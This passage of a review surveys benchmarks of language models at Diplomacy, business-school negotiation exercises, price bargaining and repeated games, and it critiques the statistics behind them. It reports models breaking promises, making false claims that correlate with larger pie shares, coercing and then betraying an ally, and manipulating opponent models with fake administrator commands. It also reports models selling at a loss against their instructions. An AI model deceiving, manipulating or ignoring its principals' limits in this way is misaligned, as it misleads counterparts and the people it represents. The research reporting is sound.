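The published scores count years from 1900. If France survives until 1925 with 10 centres, it scores 25 + 10 = 35, and if it wins in 1915 with 18 centres, it scores 25 + 18 + 10 = 53. Since survival alone is worth 25 points, the totals understate the differences between models.

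| Model | Average score | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 | ±3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 | ±3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 | ±2.7 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 38.1 | ±2.5 |
| Qwen3 (235 billion) | 35.4 | ±2.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24 billion) | 31.1 | ±1.1 |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 29.4 | ±1.0 |

Gemma's score corresponds to about four centres if it always survived, barely more than the three France starts with. o3's score corresponds to about 16 centres, or fewer if it won some games early. Larger models generally did better, but the Llama model beat a Qwen model more than three times its size. Across all the models, scores had a correlation of 0.65 with ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. General ability therefore accounts for less than half of the variation in scores.

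All the models made basic mistakes. The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of their orders as invalid, depending on the model, even though the prompt listed legal moves. Many models, especially small ones, also left more than half of their units in place.

Better instructions fixed much of this. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the prompt in three increasingly aggressive versions, the last of which told the model that holding still meant a 0% chance of winning. Playing as France, Devstral-Small won 3 of 10 games with the original prompt and 9 of 10 with the last version. The main test deliberately used a plain prompt to see how models behave without coaching, so its ranking may partly reflect which models attack without being told to.

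### The test with and without talk

o3 stayed on good terms with other powers even as its army grew, while Kimi-K2 did not, yet their scores were almost the same. Duffy and colleagues suspected that good relations were holding o3 back, because it was reluctant to take territory from its friends. To check, they ran both models again without messages.

| | o3's lead over Kimi-K2 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
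| With talk | 0.65 points | 0.79 |
| Without talk | 3.1 points | 0.021 |

Without talk, o3 was clearly better than Kimi-K2, leading by 3.1 points. With talk, it led by 0.65 points, and chance would often produce a lead that large. The test does not establish that negotiation hurt o3 or that Kimi-K2 is the better negotiator, because o3's underlying lead could be the same in both conditions. The p-values imply standard errors of about 1.3 points without talk and 2.5 with it, so the 2.45-point drop in o3's lead has a standard error of about 2.8. If the underlying lead were the same, a change this large would occur by chance nearly 40% of the time.

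Even if the change is real, it could have several causes. o3 may have lost territory by honouring agreements, or Kimi-K2 may have gained by bullying its small opponents into giving ground. Talk also adds randomness, which can hide a difference in tactical skill. Playing about 200 games per model in each version, instead of 20, would give an 80% chance of detecting a change of 2.45 points. Many research groups could afford this, since testing o3 on 20 games cost about $250.

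Kimi-K2 behaved very differently in two games. As France, it ordered Italy, played by Devstral-Small, to pull back its armies or face war. Italy complied, and Kimi-K2 invaded anyway. As Turkey against o3's Russia, Kimi-K2 handed over Constantinople in return for a ceasefire, although it could have defended the city. Russia kept advancing, and Kimi-K2 then accepted its elimination and offered Russia intelligence about Italy. A model that behaved this way would be a poor adviser. Duffy and colleagues suggest that Kimi-K2 adjusts to the strength of its opponent, but two games are too few to tell whether this or the difference in position explains its behavior.

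### Broken promises

Duffy and colleagues also used two GPT-4o judges, one to find promises in the messages and the other to check whether the next orders matched them. Over eight games each, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51%, the lowest and highest rates among four models. The models broke promises to stay neutral least often, at 10% to 30%, and broke 60% to 78% of their promises to support another unit or join an attack.

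The researchers take this as a sign that models understand which promises would limit their freedom. Some of the pattern may instead come from mistakes in writing orders. Staying neutral requires no order, whereas a support order has to name the right units and provinces, and models often got these wrong. If France meant to support Italy but wrote an invalid order, it would appear to have betrayed Italy. Human allies might draw the same conclusion, so the mistake would still hurt France, but it would not be evidence of cunning. Researchers could check by asking the model for its planned orders after each negotiation and comparing them with its promises.

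Duffy and colleagues also used the harness for a controlled test of persuasion. In a saved position where every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, the model playing Turkey had one turn of negotiation to improve relations. Mistral-Small played the other powers. Appeals to reason, fairness and empathy achieved little, while sincere apologies and lies did better, with lies succeeding 11% of the time. A fake administrator's command telling the other player that it had to obey worked 31% of the time. A foreign minister would presumably ignore such a command, so success against weak AI opponents may not reflect any skill that works on people.

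### How people and models negotiate

Victories do not show whether a model negotiates as people do. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) sorted players' messages into eight tactics: discussing moves, sharing information about other players, giving reasons, building rapport, apologising, complimenting, reassuring and expressing personal thoughts. The researchers compared a small language model's labels with their own on a sample of 128 messages, then used the model to label messages from about 4,000 games between people.

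Players who used any of the eight tactics more in a game year tended to gain more supply centres that year. The correlations ranged from 0.13 for personal thoughts to 0.24 for discussing moves, so even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 6% of the variation in gains. A program that used the tactics to predict whether a player would gain centres was right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Eventual winners also used the tactics more than losers, even when both held the same number of centres.

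These figures do not show that the tactics caused the gains. A player with a promising attack has more moves to discuss and more reason to write to allies, while a player facing defeat may receive few replies. Experiments that assigned players to use more of a tactic would separate its effect from that of the player's position in the game.

To compare models with people, the researchers took 1,000 negotiations from the human games and had three small open models (8 to 24 billion parameters) reply to the last message in each. All three differed from people and were especially poor at expressing personal thoughts and reassuring a partner. Magistral, the largest, came closest to people, and a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's step-by-step reasoning differed most. Further training on 18,420 messages from successful human turns brought all three closer to human style, but the gaps in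 reassurance and personal thoughts remained.

The retrained models did not go on to play a game, so the study cannot show whether sounding more human helps a model win. The findings fit the criticism that Cicero's messages were more about transactions than relationships, but models this small reveal little about how the leading systems negotiate.

### Diplomacy as evidence about politics

Diplomacy includes some of the hardest parts of political strategy. Players have to decide whom to trust based on private and possibly false assurances, and hold a coalition together while each member considers leaving it. The party leader in the early election example faced the same problem when her partner claimed to welcome the vote. Few other tests include real deception among several parties. Researchers can also save a position and replay it with one change, which is impossible with real political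 events.

But a Diplomacy player knows much more about the situation than a politician. Every player wants supply centres, so nobody has to work out what the others are after. A coalition partner might care most about votes, a particular law or keeping its ministers in office, and a party leader may have to find out which. Guan and colleagues point out that everything in the game except the negotiations is public and certain, and that the possible actions are limited, whereas real diplomats act on incomplete information and have almost unlimited options. Diplomacy players also never have to sell a deal to a parliament or to voters, and their armies always obey. Their grudges end with the game, but a party that betrays a coalition partner may need the same partner after the next election.

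A model's score in Diplomacy does not show which skills produced it. Cicero and Richelieu both suggest that strong planning can make up for ordinary persuasion, so a high score is weak evidence that a model could manage a coalition. A low score is also hard to interpret, because the model may just be bad at writing orders in the game's notation. Mukobi and colleagues say it is unclear how well lessons from Diplomacy transfer to real settings, and the later studies do not resolve this.

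The evidence is also limited by who played whom. Cicero faced people, but it was a specialised system from 2022. The general models in the harness faced only other models, and the scored comparison covered only games as France, which Wongkamjan and colleagues found to be the easiest power. The strongest of these models date from mid-2025, so their invalid orders and timid play may not be typical of newer models. A better test would have current models play anonymously among experienced human players, covering all seven powers and allowing longer negotiations. It would also repeat the same match-ups without messages.

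Even that would not measure how good any particular agreement was, because the value of a promise from Italy depends on everything that happens afterwards. Negotiation tests can measure an agreement's quality directly if the researcher assigns a value to every term.

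## Negotiations with scored outcomes

Researchers who score agreements term by term have mostly used business problems such as prices, salaries and licences. This makes the scores precise, but it is less certain how far they apply to politics.

### Measuring a deal

A party's BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement, is what it gets if talks fail. Suppose a museum is selling an old printing press to a collector. A dealer has already offered 300, so the museum should refuse anything lower. The collector could buy an equally good press elsewhere for 500, so he should refuse to pay more. The range from 300 to 500 is the zone of possible agreement, in which a deal leaves both sides better off than walking away.

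The total pie is the value a deal creates for all parties beyond their BATNAs, here 500 − 300 = 200. A party's pie share is the fraction of that value it captures. If they settle on 380:

Buyer's share = (500 − 380) / 200 = 60%

Seller's share = (380 − 300) / 200 = 40%

A different price would change only the shares, but a different BATNA would also change the total. If the dealer had offered 360, the total would be 140, and the same price of 380 would give the museum only 20 of it, or 14%. The price alone therefore doesn't show who bargained well.

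### Creating value and claiming it

When a deal has several terms, the parties can also increase the total value they share. Suppose a green party and a liberal party are negotiating a coalition and disagree about a rail programme and a tax cut. The green party values getting its way at 70 points on rail and 30 on tax, while the liberals value it at 20 on rail and 80 on tax. Each party expects 20 points if the talks fail.

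If they meet halfway on both issues, each gets 50 points and the total pie is 60. If the green party gets its railways and the liberals get their tax cut, they score 70 and 80, and the total pie is 110, the largest possible. The halfway deal looks fair but achieves only 55% of that maximum. Negotiation researchers call enlarging the pie "creating value" and taking a larger share of it "claiming value", and a negotiator can be good at one and bad at the other.

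Parties can also create value when they expect different things to happen. An inventor who thinks regulators have a 60% chance of approving her device values a bonus of 100, paid on approval, at 60. A firm that puts the chance at 20% expects the bonus to cost it 20. Two parties that disagree about next year's tax revenue could agree on a spending rise that depends on that revenue. At most one of them is right about the odds, so some of the value they expect may not materialize.

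Scored bargaining between programs predates chatbots. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduced NegotiationArena, an early platform for testing language models at negotiation, and compared four of them. According to *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), it showed that the models bargained in similar ways whatever the context. Later tests use more models, and some include people.

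### Thirteen models in business-school exercises

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of models with people. It uses six exercises adapted from negotiation courses at an American business school. Two are about a single price, one for a contractor's work and the other for a small property. Two are about job offers that cover salary, bonus, start date, location and other terms. One is about licensing an invention that regulators may not approve. In each, two negotiators exchange messages for up to six rounds, and neither knows how much the other values the terms or what the other's best alternative to a deal (BATNA) is worth.

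The sixth exercise has no possible deal, because the buyer of a site insists on complete freedom to change its use and the seller will not sell unless the current use continues. The researchers used it to screen models, keeping only those that walked away in all six attempts. Of the 232 models that responded reliably, 83 (more than a third) agreed to a deal at least once. In politics, agreeing to something that a party has ruled out entirely would be a serious mistake.

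After further checks, and after adding some newly released models, the researchers had 13. They collected more than 25,000 transcripts. To rank the models, they had each one play every other in both roles, and fitted this equation to the pie shares:

log(μ / (1 − μ)) = θᵢ − θⱼ + γx + φ

Here μ is the pie share that model i can expect against model j, and θᵢ and θⱼ are the two models' skills. The term γx adjusts for who speaks first, and φ adjusts for any built-in advantage of one role in that exercise. If the right-hand side is 0, the expected split is 50–50, and if it is 0.5, model i can expect 62%. Using shares instead of wins and losses distinguishes a narrow advantage from a large one.

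Across the three exercises used for the ranking, GPT-5 came first with a skill of 0.222, and Grok 4.1 Fast came second with 0.130. That gap implies a split of about 52–48 if neither has another advantage. Against ERNIE 4.5, which came last, GPT-5 would be expected to get about 64% of the pie. Speaking order mattered more than the gap between the top two, as speaking first lowered a model's share by about 5 points. The equation's predictions for individual negotiations were wrong by 14 points on average, so one negotiation is weak evidence of which model is better.

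The ranking also depended heavily on the type of negotiation:

| Model | Rank on price | Rank on deals with several terms | False claims per 100 messages, price | False claims per 100 messages, several terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 4 | 29 | 20 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 2 | 23 | 16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 8 | 35 | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7 | 7 | 24 | 48 |
| o4-mini | 8 | 13 | 47 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 1 | 36 | 23 |

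Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first of 13 models when there were several terms to trade, but eleventh when haggling over price, where GPT-5 could expect to take about 69% of the value at stake against it. Several models near the top of the several-terms ranking are too close to separate, but Claude Opus 4.5's drop between the two rankings is too large to be chance. A government that chose a model to advise on coalition talks by its skill at haggling could easily choose the wrong one.

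### Models against trained students

Zhu and colleagues also had business students negotiate against GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. In the property exercise, GPT-5 took an average of 60.3% of the $200,000 pie across 68 completed deals. The researchers chose these deals so that GPT-5 and the student spoke first equally often.

The difference is statistically clear, but skill may not explain all of it. The students always sold and GPT-5 always bought, and no students bargained with each other over the same property. If buyers have an advantage in this exercise, GPT-5 benefited from it every time. Such advantages can be large, since the ranking equation for the contractor exercise implies that one role would take about 62% of the pie between equally skilled models. Having half of the students buy would have separated skill from role.

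The job-offer exercise did assign roles at random. The students had just received extra coaching on deals with several terms, and GPT-5 had a tracker and a planner to help it. Over 40 deals, GPT-5 took 46.2% of the pie and the students 53.8%, a difference that is not statistically significant. The sample was too small to show that they are equally good. The researchers calculate that they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was fairly large, equivalent to a split of about 64–36.

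To measure value creation, the researchers compared 23 pairs of students with pairs of copies of each model in another job-offer negotiation. The student pairs achieved 87% of the maximum joint value on average. Without scaffolding, GPT-5 (96%), Gemini 3 Pro (95%) and Grok 4 (94%) did significantly better than the students, six models did significantly worse, and the other four did not differ significantly. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lowest, at 75%. A model may find trades more easily with a copy of itself than with a stranger, although the students in each pair had also had the same training.

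The students are a better human baseline than most in this field because they had spent a semester learning to negotiate. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which professional negotiators did not significantly outperform trained students. But nobody has given these exercises to diplomats or party negotiators. The newest model tested, GPT-5.2, dates from December 2025, so the leading systems of late 2026 may do better.

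### What scaffolding changed

The scaffolding had two parts, both hidden from the other side. Before each message, a tracker summarised the offers so far and guessed what the other side cared about. A planner then set a goal for the round and drafted a package. With this scaffolding, six of the 13 models improved significantly on the value-creation exercise. No model remained significantly worse than the student pairs, and five were now significantly better. Models that were already strong gained little. When the researchers tested 12 models with the tracker alone, only three improved significantly, so the planner seems to matter too.

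But these averages include only negotiations that ended in a deal that both sides recorded identically. Scaffolding made such deals rarer for some models. If a failure counts as zero joint value, which is how the researchers define it, the results change:

| Model | Average for completed deals, without → with scaffolding | Completed deals out of 20 | Average counting failures as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
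| GPT-5 | 96% → 97% | 19 → 19 | 91% → 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% → 90% | 19 → 20 | 76% → 90% |
| Grok-3 | 85% → 96% | 19 → 15 | 81% → 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81% → 90% | 18 → 16 | 72% → 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% → 86% | 20 → 12 | 75% → 52% |

Claude Opus 4.5 gained on both measures. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached better deals with the help, but so many fewer of them that it did worse overall. Grok 4's lead over the students also disappears on this measure, because two of its 20 negotiations failed. This comparison assumes that every student pair reached a deal. With only 20 negotiations per model, the changes in the number of deals are uncertain. Still, a failed coalition negotiation can lead to another election, so a test of political bargaining should count failures.

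Scaffolding also made some models worse at arithmetic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly calculated the value of its own final deal 80% of the time without scaffolding and 57% with it. The researchers suggest that the extra notes overloaded the models, which already had long instructions and scoring rules to follow.

### False claims and pie share

Zhu and colleagues had an AI judge that could see each exercise's private facts count the false claims in each message. Over the three exercises, Grok 4 made 11 false claims per 100 messages, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 32, GPT-5.2 made 34 and Gemini 3 Pro made 40. Many models made more false claims when negotiating prices, where most arguments concern costs or rival quotes that the other side cannot check, but Gemini 3 Pro made fewer.

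Models that made more false claims than their opponents tended to get a slightly larger share of the pie. In 3,270 deals with several terms, a typical difference in false claims (one standard deviation) was associated with 1.9 more points of pie share. One extra false claim per message, which is a very large difference, was associated with 3.2 more points. A typical advantage on a second AI score, for reputation (how suitable a negotiator seemed for repeat business), was associated with 1.8 fewer points.

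These are correlations, so they do not show that lying raised anyone's share. A negotiator with a weak case may lie more, and one that pushes hard may lie more and win more. The analysis also left out the price exercises, so it does not show whether false claims helped there. Each negotiation was a single encounter, so nobody could punish a liar afterward. In a coalition that has to last four years, losing a partner's trust could matter more than gaining two extra points at the start.

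### Friendly bargainers and tough ones

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition, organised mostly at MIT, to find out which style of bargaining works. In it, 278 people from over 40 countries wrote instructions for AI agents, which then held 180,098 negotiations with one another over things such as a used chair, a rental contract and a job. Another AI model scored each set of instructions for warmth (being friendly and understanding) and dominance (being assertive and pressing one's own interests).

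Warm agents did better overall, getting more for themselves, creating more value and leaving a better impression on their opponents. They did better because they reached agreement more often. When a negotiation over several terms ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones. For example, a warm agent that agrees 90% of the time and earns 50 points per deal would average 45 points per negotiation, while a cold agent that agrees 75% of the time and earns 55 would average about 41. Dominant agents took more when they reached a deal, but their negotiations ran longer, and long negotiations were more likely to fail.

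Some entrants also relied on tactics that would not work on a human minister, such as text meant to manipulate the opposing AI.

The participants chose their own instructions, so those who wrote warm ones may also have written instructions that were better in other ways. AI agents also supplied the ratings of how satisfied opponents felt. In a check against human ratings, the correlation was 0.58, so the AI ratings accounted for only about a third of the variation in the human ones.

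Bergemann and colleagues seem to reach a different conclusion. They had five models from 2025 bargain over the prices of 600 items from online listings. Every model bought from and sold to every other model and itself, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. Each side knew only its own price limit. Models made offers through a fixed command, separate from their messages, so it was always clear which prices were binding. All the models received the same tactical advice, such as to open aggressively.

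OpenAI's o3 made the toughest opening offers. When selling, it first asked for an average of about three times the lowest price it could accept, while the other models asked for about twice theirs. It took 77% of the value at stake as a seller and 47% as a buyer, and closed the most deals in both roles (96% as a seller and 98% as a buyer). Among buyers, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest, got the smallest share (24%) and closed the fewest deals (86%).

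The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because an agent can be friendly in tone while refusing to move on price. o3 did lower its price after its high opening, and it did so faster than any other seller. A comparison of five models is also not strong evidence about tactics, since o3 is the newest kind of model in the group and could have won for other reasons. An experiment that varied one model's opening price and kept everything else the same would test the tactic directly.

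The sellers also had an advantage, because they always named the first price. When o3 played itself, the seller took 68%. This is another reason to interpret GPT-5's success as a buyer against students cautiously, since role can affect results as much as skill.

In a third of the listings, the buyer's limit was below the seller's, so any sale would leave at least one side worse off. The models mostly refused to make a deal. But when o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 agreed to sell at a loss in 11.5% of these cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%, even though their instructions forbade it and told them to check the sums before accepting. o3 never got a copy of itself to sell at a loss. A model that respects its limits against a weak opponent may therefore break them against a strong one, so a test of whether a model keeps to a minister's red lines needs a strong opponent.

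Bergemann and colleagues then trained two small open models to bargain. Training on example negotiations roughly doubled the share the models captured but made them reach fewer deals. Further training that rewarded good results restored the deal rate but lost some of the increase in share. The researchers attribute the loss to the reward, which did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal.

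### Language models against specialised programs

A language model may not be the best tool for a negotiation that is only about numbers. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) simulated a freight market in which companies that ship goods bargain with carriers over price. They mainly compared nine specialised programs, some with handwritten rules and others that searched, optimised or learned from examples. They then tested nine language models against three of these programs in the same market.

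Each language model played both roles, which gave 36 comparisons with the two strongest programs. The language models did significantly worse in 32 and significantly better in none, and the other four were inconclusive. Against the weakest program, they lost ten comparisons and won four, and four were inconclusive. Two of the wins are misleading, because the weakest program lost money on average and the models beat it mainly by failing to get any business, which scored zero.

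All nine were open models that the researchers ran on a single workstation, so the result is not direct evidence about the leading commercial systems. Some failures came from the equipment. The largest DeepSeek model got business only 2.5% of the time because it kept exceeding a 90-second limit. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, made the highest average profit of any player in the shipper role, though the lead was too small to be significant. The players also exchanged only prices, without the arguments or trades across several terms where a language model might be expected to help in political bargaining.

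The results for the specialised programs are more relevant to politics. In this market, a carrier could agree a price and still lose the job if the shipper found a better offer. One program, which had learned to bargain only in isolated pairs, won business 62% of the time in a balanced market but only 16% when there were fewer shippers. It negotiated prices that were good for itself but too high to beat its rivals. A small party that drives a hard bargain with a possible coalition partner runs the same risk if the partner could form a coalition with someone else.

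### Talks among several parties

Most scored tests have only two sides, so they avoid a basic difficulty of negotiations among three or more: a party left out of a deal can break it by offering one of the members more. Suppose three parties hold 45, 30 and 25 seats in a parliament of 100, and any two of them can form a government and divide 100 points. The largest party offers the middle one 40 points and keeps 60. The smallest party, which would be left out, offers the middle party 50. The largest then offers the smallest 60 and keeps 40. That would leave the middle party with nothing, so it can offer the largest 50.

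This could go on forever, because whoever is left out can always offer one of the partners more and still gain. Game theorists say such a game has an "empty core". The parties also have no fixed BATNAs. For example, what the middle party gets if its talks with the largest fail depends on what the smallest is offering. A researcher can still count each party's points at the end, but pie shares no longer have the clear meaning they had in the museum's sale of its printing press.

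Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) scored groups of models in multi-party negotiation games with several issues and adjustable difficulty, and found that newer models did much better than older ones. But de Avila-Armenta and colleagues report that other researchers reproduced the test in 2026 and found its rankings less objective than they first appeared. There is far less evidence on multi-party talks than on two-sided deals. Diplomacy has shifting alliances but doesn't score each agreement, so neither approach measures how well a model would put together a three-party coalition.

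### What carries over to political bargaining

Some of these skills should be useful in politics. Coalition talks and budget negotiations involve packages of terms, and a model that identifies that one side cares more about railways and the other about taxes could suggest a better deal than a halfway compromise on each. There is fairly strong evidence that good models can do this at least as well as trained students in exercises with clear scoring rules. Political negotiations differ from these exercises in three important ways.

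Unlike a model in these exercises, a party leader isn't given a table of points. She has to work out what her members and voters want, and may get it wrong. Suppose the green party's leaders believe that railways are worth 70 points and tax 30, but its voters feel the other way round. Conceding on tax to win on railways would look like the best trade, but it would give the party only 30 points, while splitting both issues halfway would give it 50. A model that was excellent at finding trades would therefore make things worse by following its instructions. The exercises never test whether a model would question the numbers.

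Promises are also harder to enforce in a real coalition. In the tests, both sides receive what they agreed as soon as the negotiation ends. In government, the liberals might get their tax cut in the first budget and the green party its railways in year three. If the government has a 60% chance of lasting that long, the railways are worth 0.6 × 70 = 42 points, less than the 50 from the halfway deal. A good adviser to the green party would ask for some of the track to be laid first, or for the tax cut to wait. The licence exercise includes a payment that depends on a future event, but not the risk that the other side will refuse to pay.

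Politicians also negotiate agreements that other people can reject. In November 2018, Theresa May's government and the European Union agreed terms for Britain's departure, and two months later the House of Commons rejected the deal by a majority of 230. A score based only on the two negotiating sides would have counted that agreement as a success. Needing approval can also help a negotiator, because a prime minister who can credibly say that parliament would never accept a concession has a reason to refuse it.

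Researchers could add some of these features without giving up exact scores. They could give a model a vague brief and let it question simulated party members, each with hidden preferences, before the talks begin. They could also let either side break its promises in a later round, and make the deal depend on a final vote of the members. A model that first asked its members what they wanted might then beat one that was better at haggling.

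## Simple games, and whether skill at them carries over to politics

Many researchers test strategy with games that are far simpler than a coalition negotiation, because mathematicians have worked out what good play looks like in them. Leading models are now very good at some of these games, but it is much less certain whether that skill would help a party leader.

### Three games and their benchmarks

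In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect, which means betraying the other for one's own gain. Suppose two rival parties are deciding whether to keep a truce on personal attacks. Party A's points come first in each cell:

| | B keeps the truce | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the truce** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A attacks** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

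If B keeps the truce, A gets 5 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If B attacks, A gets 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. A does better by attacking whether or not B keeps the truce, so in a single round two self-interested parties both attack and get 1 each. They would have got 3 each if both had held back. Both attacking is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only its own choice.

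Repetition can make the truce worth keeping, because a player can punish a betrayal later. Suppose the game has a chance p of ending after each round, and B will keep the truce until A breaks it, then attack for good. A expects 3/p points from keeping the truce and 5 + (1 − p)/p from breaking it at once. Keeping it is at least as good when:

3/p ≥ 5 + (1 − p)/p, which simplifies to p ≤ 0.5

If the game has a 10% chance of ending after each round, the truce earns 30 points and betrayal earns 14. If the chance is 75%, the truce earns 4 and betrayal about 5.3. So a good player should be willing to cooperate when the game will probably continue, and defect when it will probably end. If both players know which round is the last, in theory they should defect in every round. Nobody can punish a betrayal in the last round, so both players will defect there. That removes the reason to cooperate in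 the round before, and so on back to the start.

In a coordination game, the players gain only by making the same choice. A well-known version, the Battle of the Sexes, has a couple choosing between football and ballet. She prefers football, he prefers ballet, and both would rather be together than apart:

| | He chooses football | He chooses ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **She chooses football** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
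| **She chooses ballet** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

Both matching outcomes are equilibria, and theory does not determine which one the players should pick. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses at random, picking their own favourite 10 times in 17. They would then meet only 48% of the time and average 4.1 points a round. If they took turns, each would average 8.5 points, and people who play the game repeatedly often settle on this.

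In the guessing game, everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, their average will be about 50 and the best guess is 33. If they have all worked that out, the best guess is 22, then 15, and so on down to 0, the only equilibrium. But 0 usually loses, because few groups reason that far. In experiments that the economist Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, many first guesses fell near 33 and 22.

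A player can reach 0 by following the game's logic, but answering 24 requires judging how far other people will follow it, which is the skill campaign strategists mostly need. An answer of 0 from a model is also poor evidence of reasoning, because the model has probably read that 0 is the textbook answer.

### GPT-4 as a partner

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two older OpenAI models play 1,224 games of ten rounds each. They divided a model's score by the most it could have earned if both players had acted in its favour. GPT-4 did best, scoring 85% overall, 99% in games where both players want the same outcome, 87% in games like the prisoner's dilemma and 80% in games like the Battle of the Sexes. This measure favours selfish play, because a model that exploits a trusting partner scores higher than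 one that cooperates.

After a program defected once, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again, even though the program cooperated in every later round. In this version of the game, mutual cooperation gave each player 8 points, mutual defection gave each 5, and a player who defected on a cooperator got 10 while the cooperator got nothing. If GPT-4 cooperated only in the first round, it finished with 90 points, compared with 72 if it had forgiven the program, but the two players together got 100 points instead of 154. A real partner treated this way would soon stop cooperating. GPT-4 did start to cooperate again when the researchers told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes.

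GPT-4 did unusually badly in the Battle of the Sexes. Its partner was a program that alternated between the two options, but GPT-4 chose its own preferred option every time. They matched in half the rounds, so GPT-4 averaged 5 points instead of the 8.5 it would have averaged by alternating too. When the researchers asked it to predict the program's next move, it predicted the alternation correctly from the fifth round on, but it didn't use those predictions when choosing its own moves. Asking it to predict its partner's move before choosing its own improved coordination, including with human players, who also became more likely to think their partner was human.

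Those models are old, and newer ones vary in how well they coordinate. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), which also used the Battle of the Sexes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly by the final rounds and GPT-4o did moderately well, while Llama 3.1 405B still mostly failed.

### Tournaments and temperaments

In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod published the results of a computer tournament in which programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The winner was tit for tat, a very simple program that cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, by Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros, reports seven similar tournaments that included language models. Most began with 24 players, two copies each of ten classic programs, a Google model and an OpenAI model. In each of five phases, every player played every other, and then strategies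 that scored well gained copies while those that scored poorly lost them. The payoffs were those in the truce table above. The models were told the chance that a match would end after each round, which was 10%, 25% or 75%.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's behaviour fits the theory, which puts the turning point at 50%. GPT-4o mini cooperated most when cooperating was least wise. In the 75% tournament, Gemini grew from two copies to 16, and GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase.

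In the last tournament, Claude 3 Haiku joined the other two. After an opponent betrayed it, Claude cooperated in the next round 63% of the time, GPT-4o mini 47% and Gemini 9%. Although Claude was the most forgiving, it finished with five copies, compared with six for Gemini and three for GPT-4o mini.

Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that each company's models have a lasting strategic style. They describe Gemini as ruthless and flexible, OpenAI's models as trusting, and Claude as forgiving. But they ran each main condition only once, with small, cheap models. In the 10% tournament, the cooperation rates of Gemini and GPT-4o mini differed by less than 3 points. In the 25% tournament, no strategy gained or lost a copy, so the result could not show which strategy was better. The model that adapted was also not the strongest player overall. The biggest winner in the 10% tournament was a program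 that guesses which of four known strategies it faces and plays the best reply, which grew from two copies to seven.

They also argue that the uncertain ending made memorised answers nearly useless, so the models must have been reasoning. This is only partly convincing, because Gemini could have recalled one of the field's best-known results, that cooperation depends on the chance of meeting again, and applied it to the number in the prompt. That would still be useful in an adviser, but it is weak evidence that the model could cope with a situation that no textbook covers.

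### New games and current models

The card games that Shadarevian and colleagues generate are better evidence about current systems, because the models cannot have memorised them. Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches of 50 such games. The strengths below are in chips per game relative to the average of the twelve:

| Model | Strength | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.72 | 0.52 to 0.94 |
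| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.63 | 0.42 to 0.84 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.45 | 0.24 to 0.64 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | −0.03 to 0.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −2.67 to −2.45 |

The leaders' intervals overlap, so their order is uncertain, but they are far ahead of the weakest model. Their lead is larger in games where the value of a move depends most on what happens later.

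The researchers solved 27 of the games exactly, so they could also compare models with perfect play. Against an opponent playing the equilibrium, the five leading models broke even, and the three weakest lost 0.88 chips a deal. GPT-6 Astra chose an optimal move 99.1% of the time.

That result doesn't show how the models would do against an opponent who can learn their habits. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock is as good as any other strategy against someone who plays each option a third of the time, so it produces no measurable mistakes. But a human opponent would notice after a few rounds and play paper. The leading models rarely vary their moves as perfect play requires. Shadarevian and colleagues estimate that the best of them lose only about 0.06 chips a deal this way, but the matches were single deals without memory, so no opponent had time to spot a habit.

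For the same reason, the benchmark barely tests how well a model reads another player. The trials against fixed programs were scored from 0 for the worst possible reply to 1 for the best, though chance can push a score slightly above 1. GPT-5.4 scored 1.02 when it knew the program's strategy and 0.81 when it did not, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.01 and 0.71. Models that wrote more about planning ahead tended to win more in games that reward planning, but writing more about the opponent did not bring a similar gain.

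### Changing the story or the payoffs

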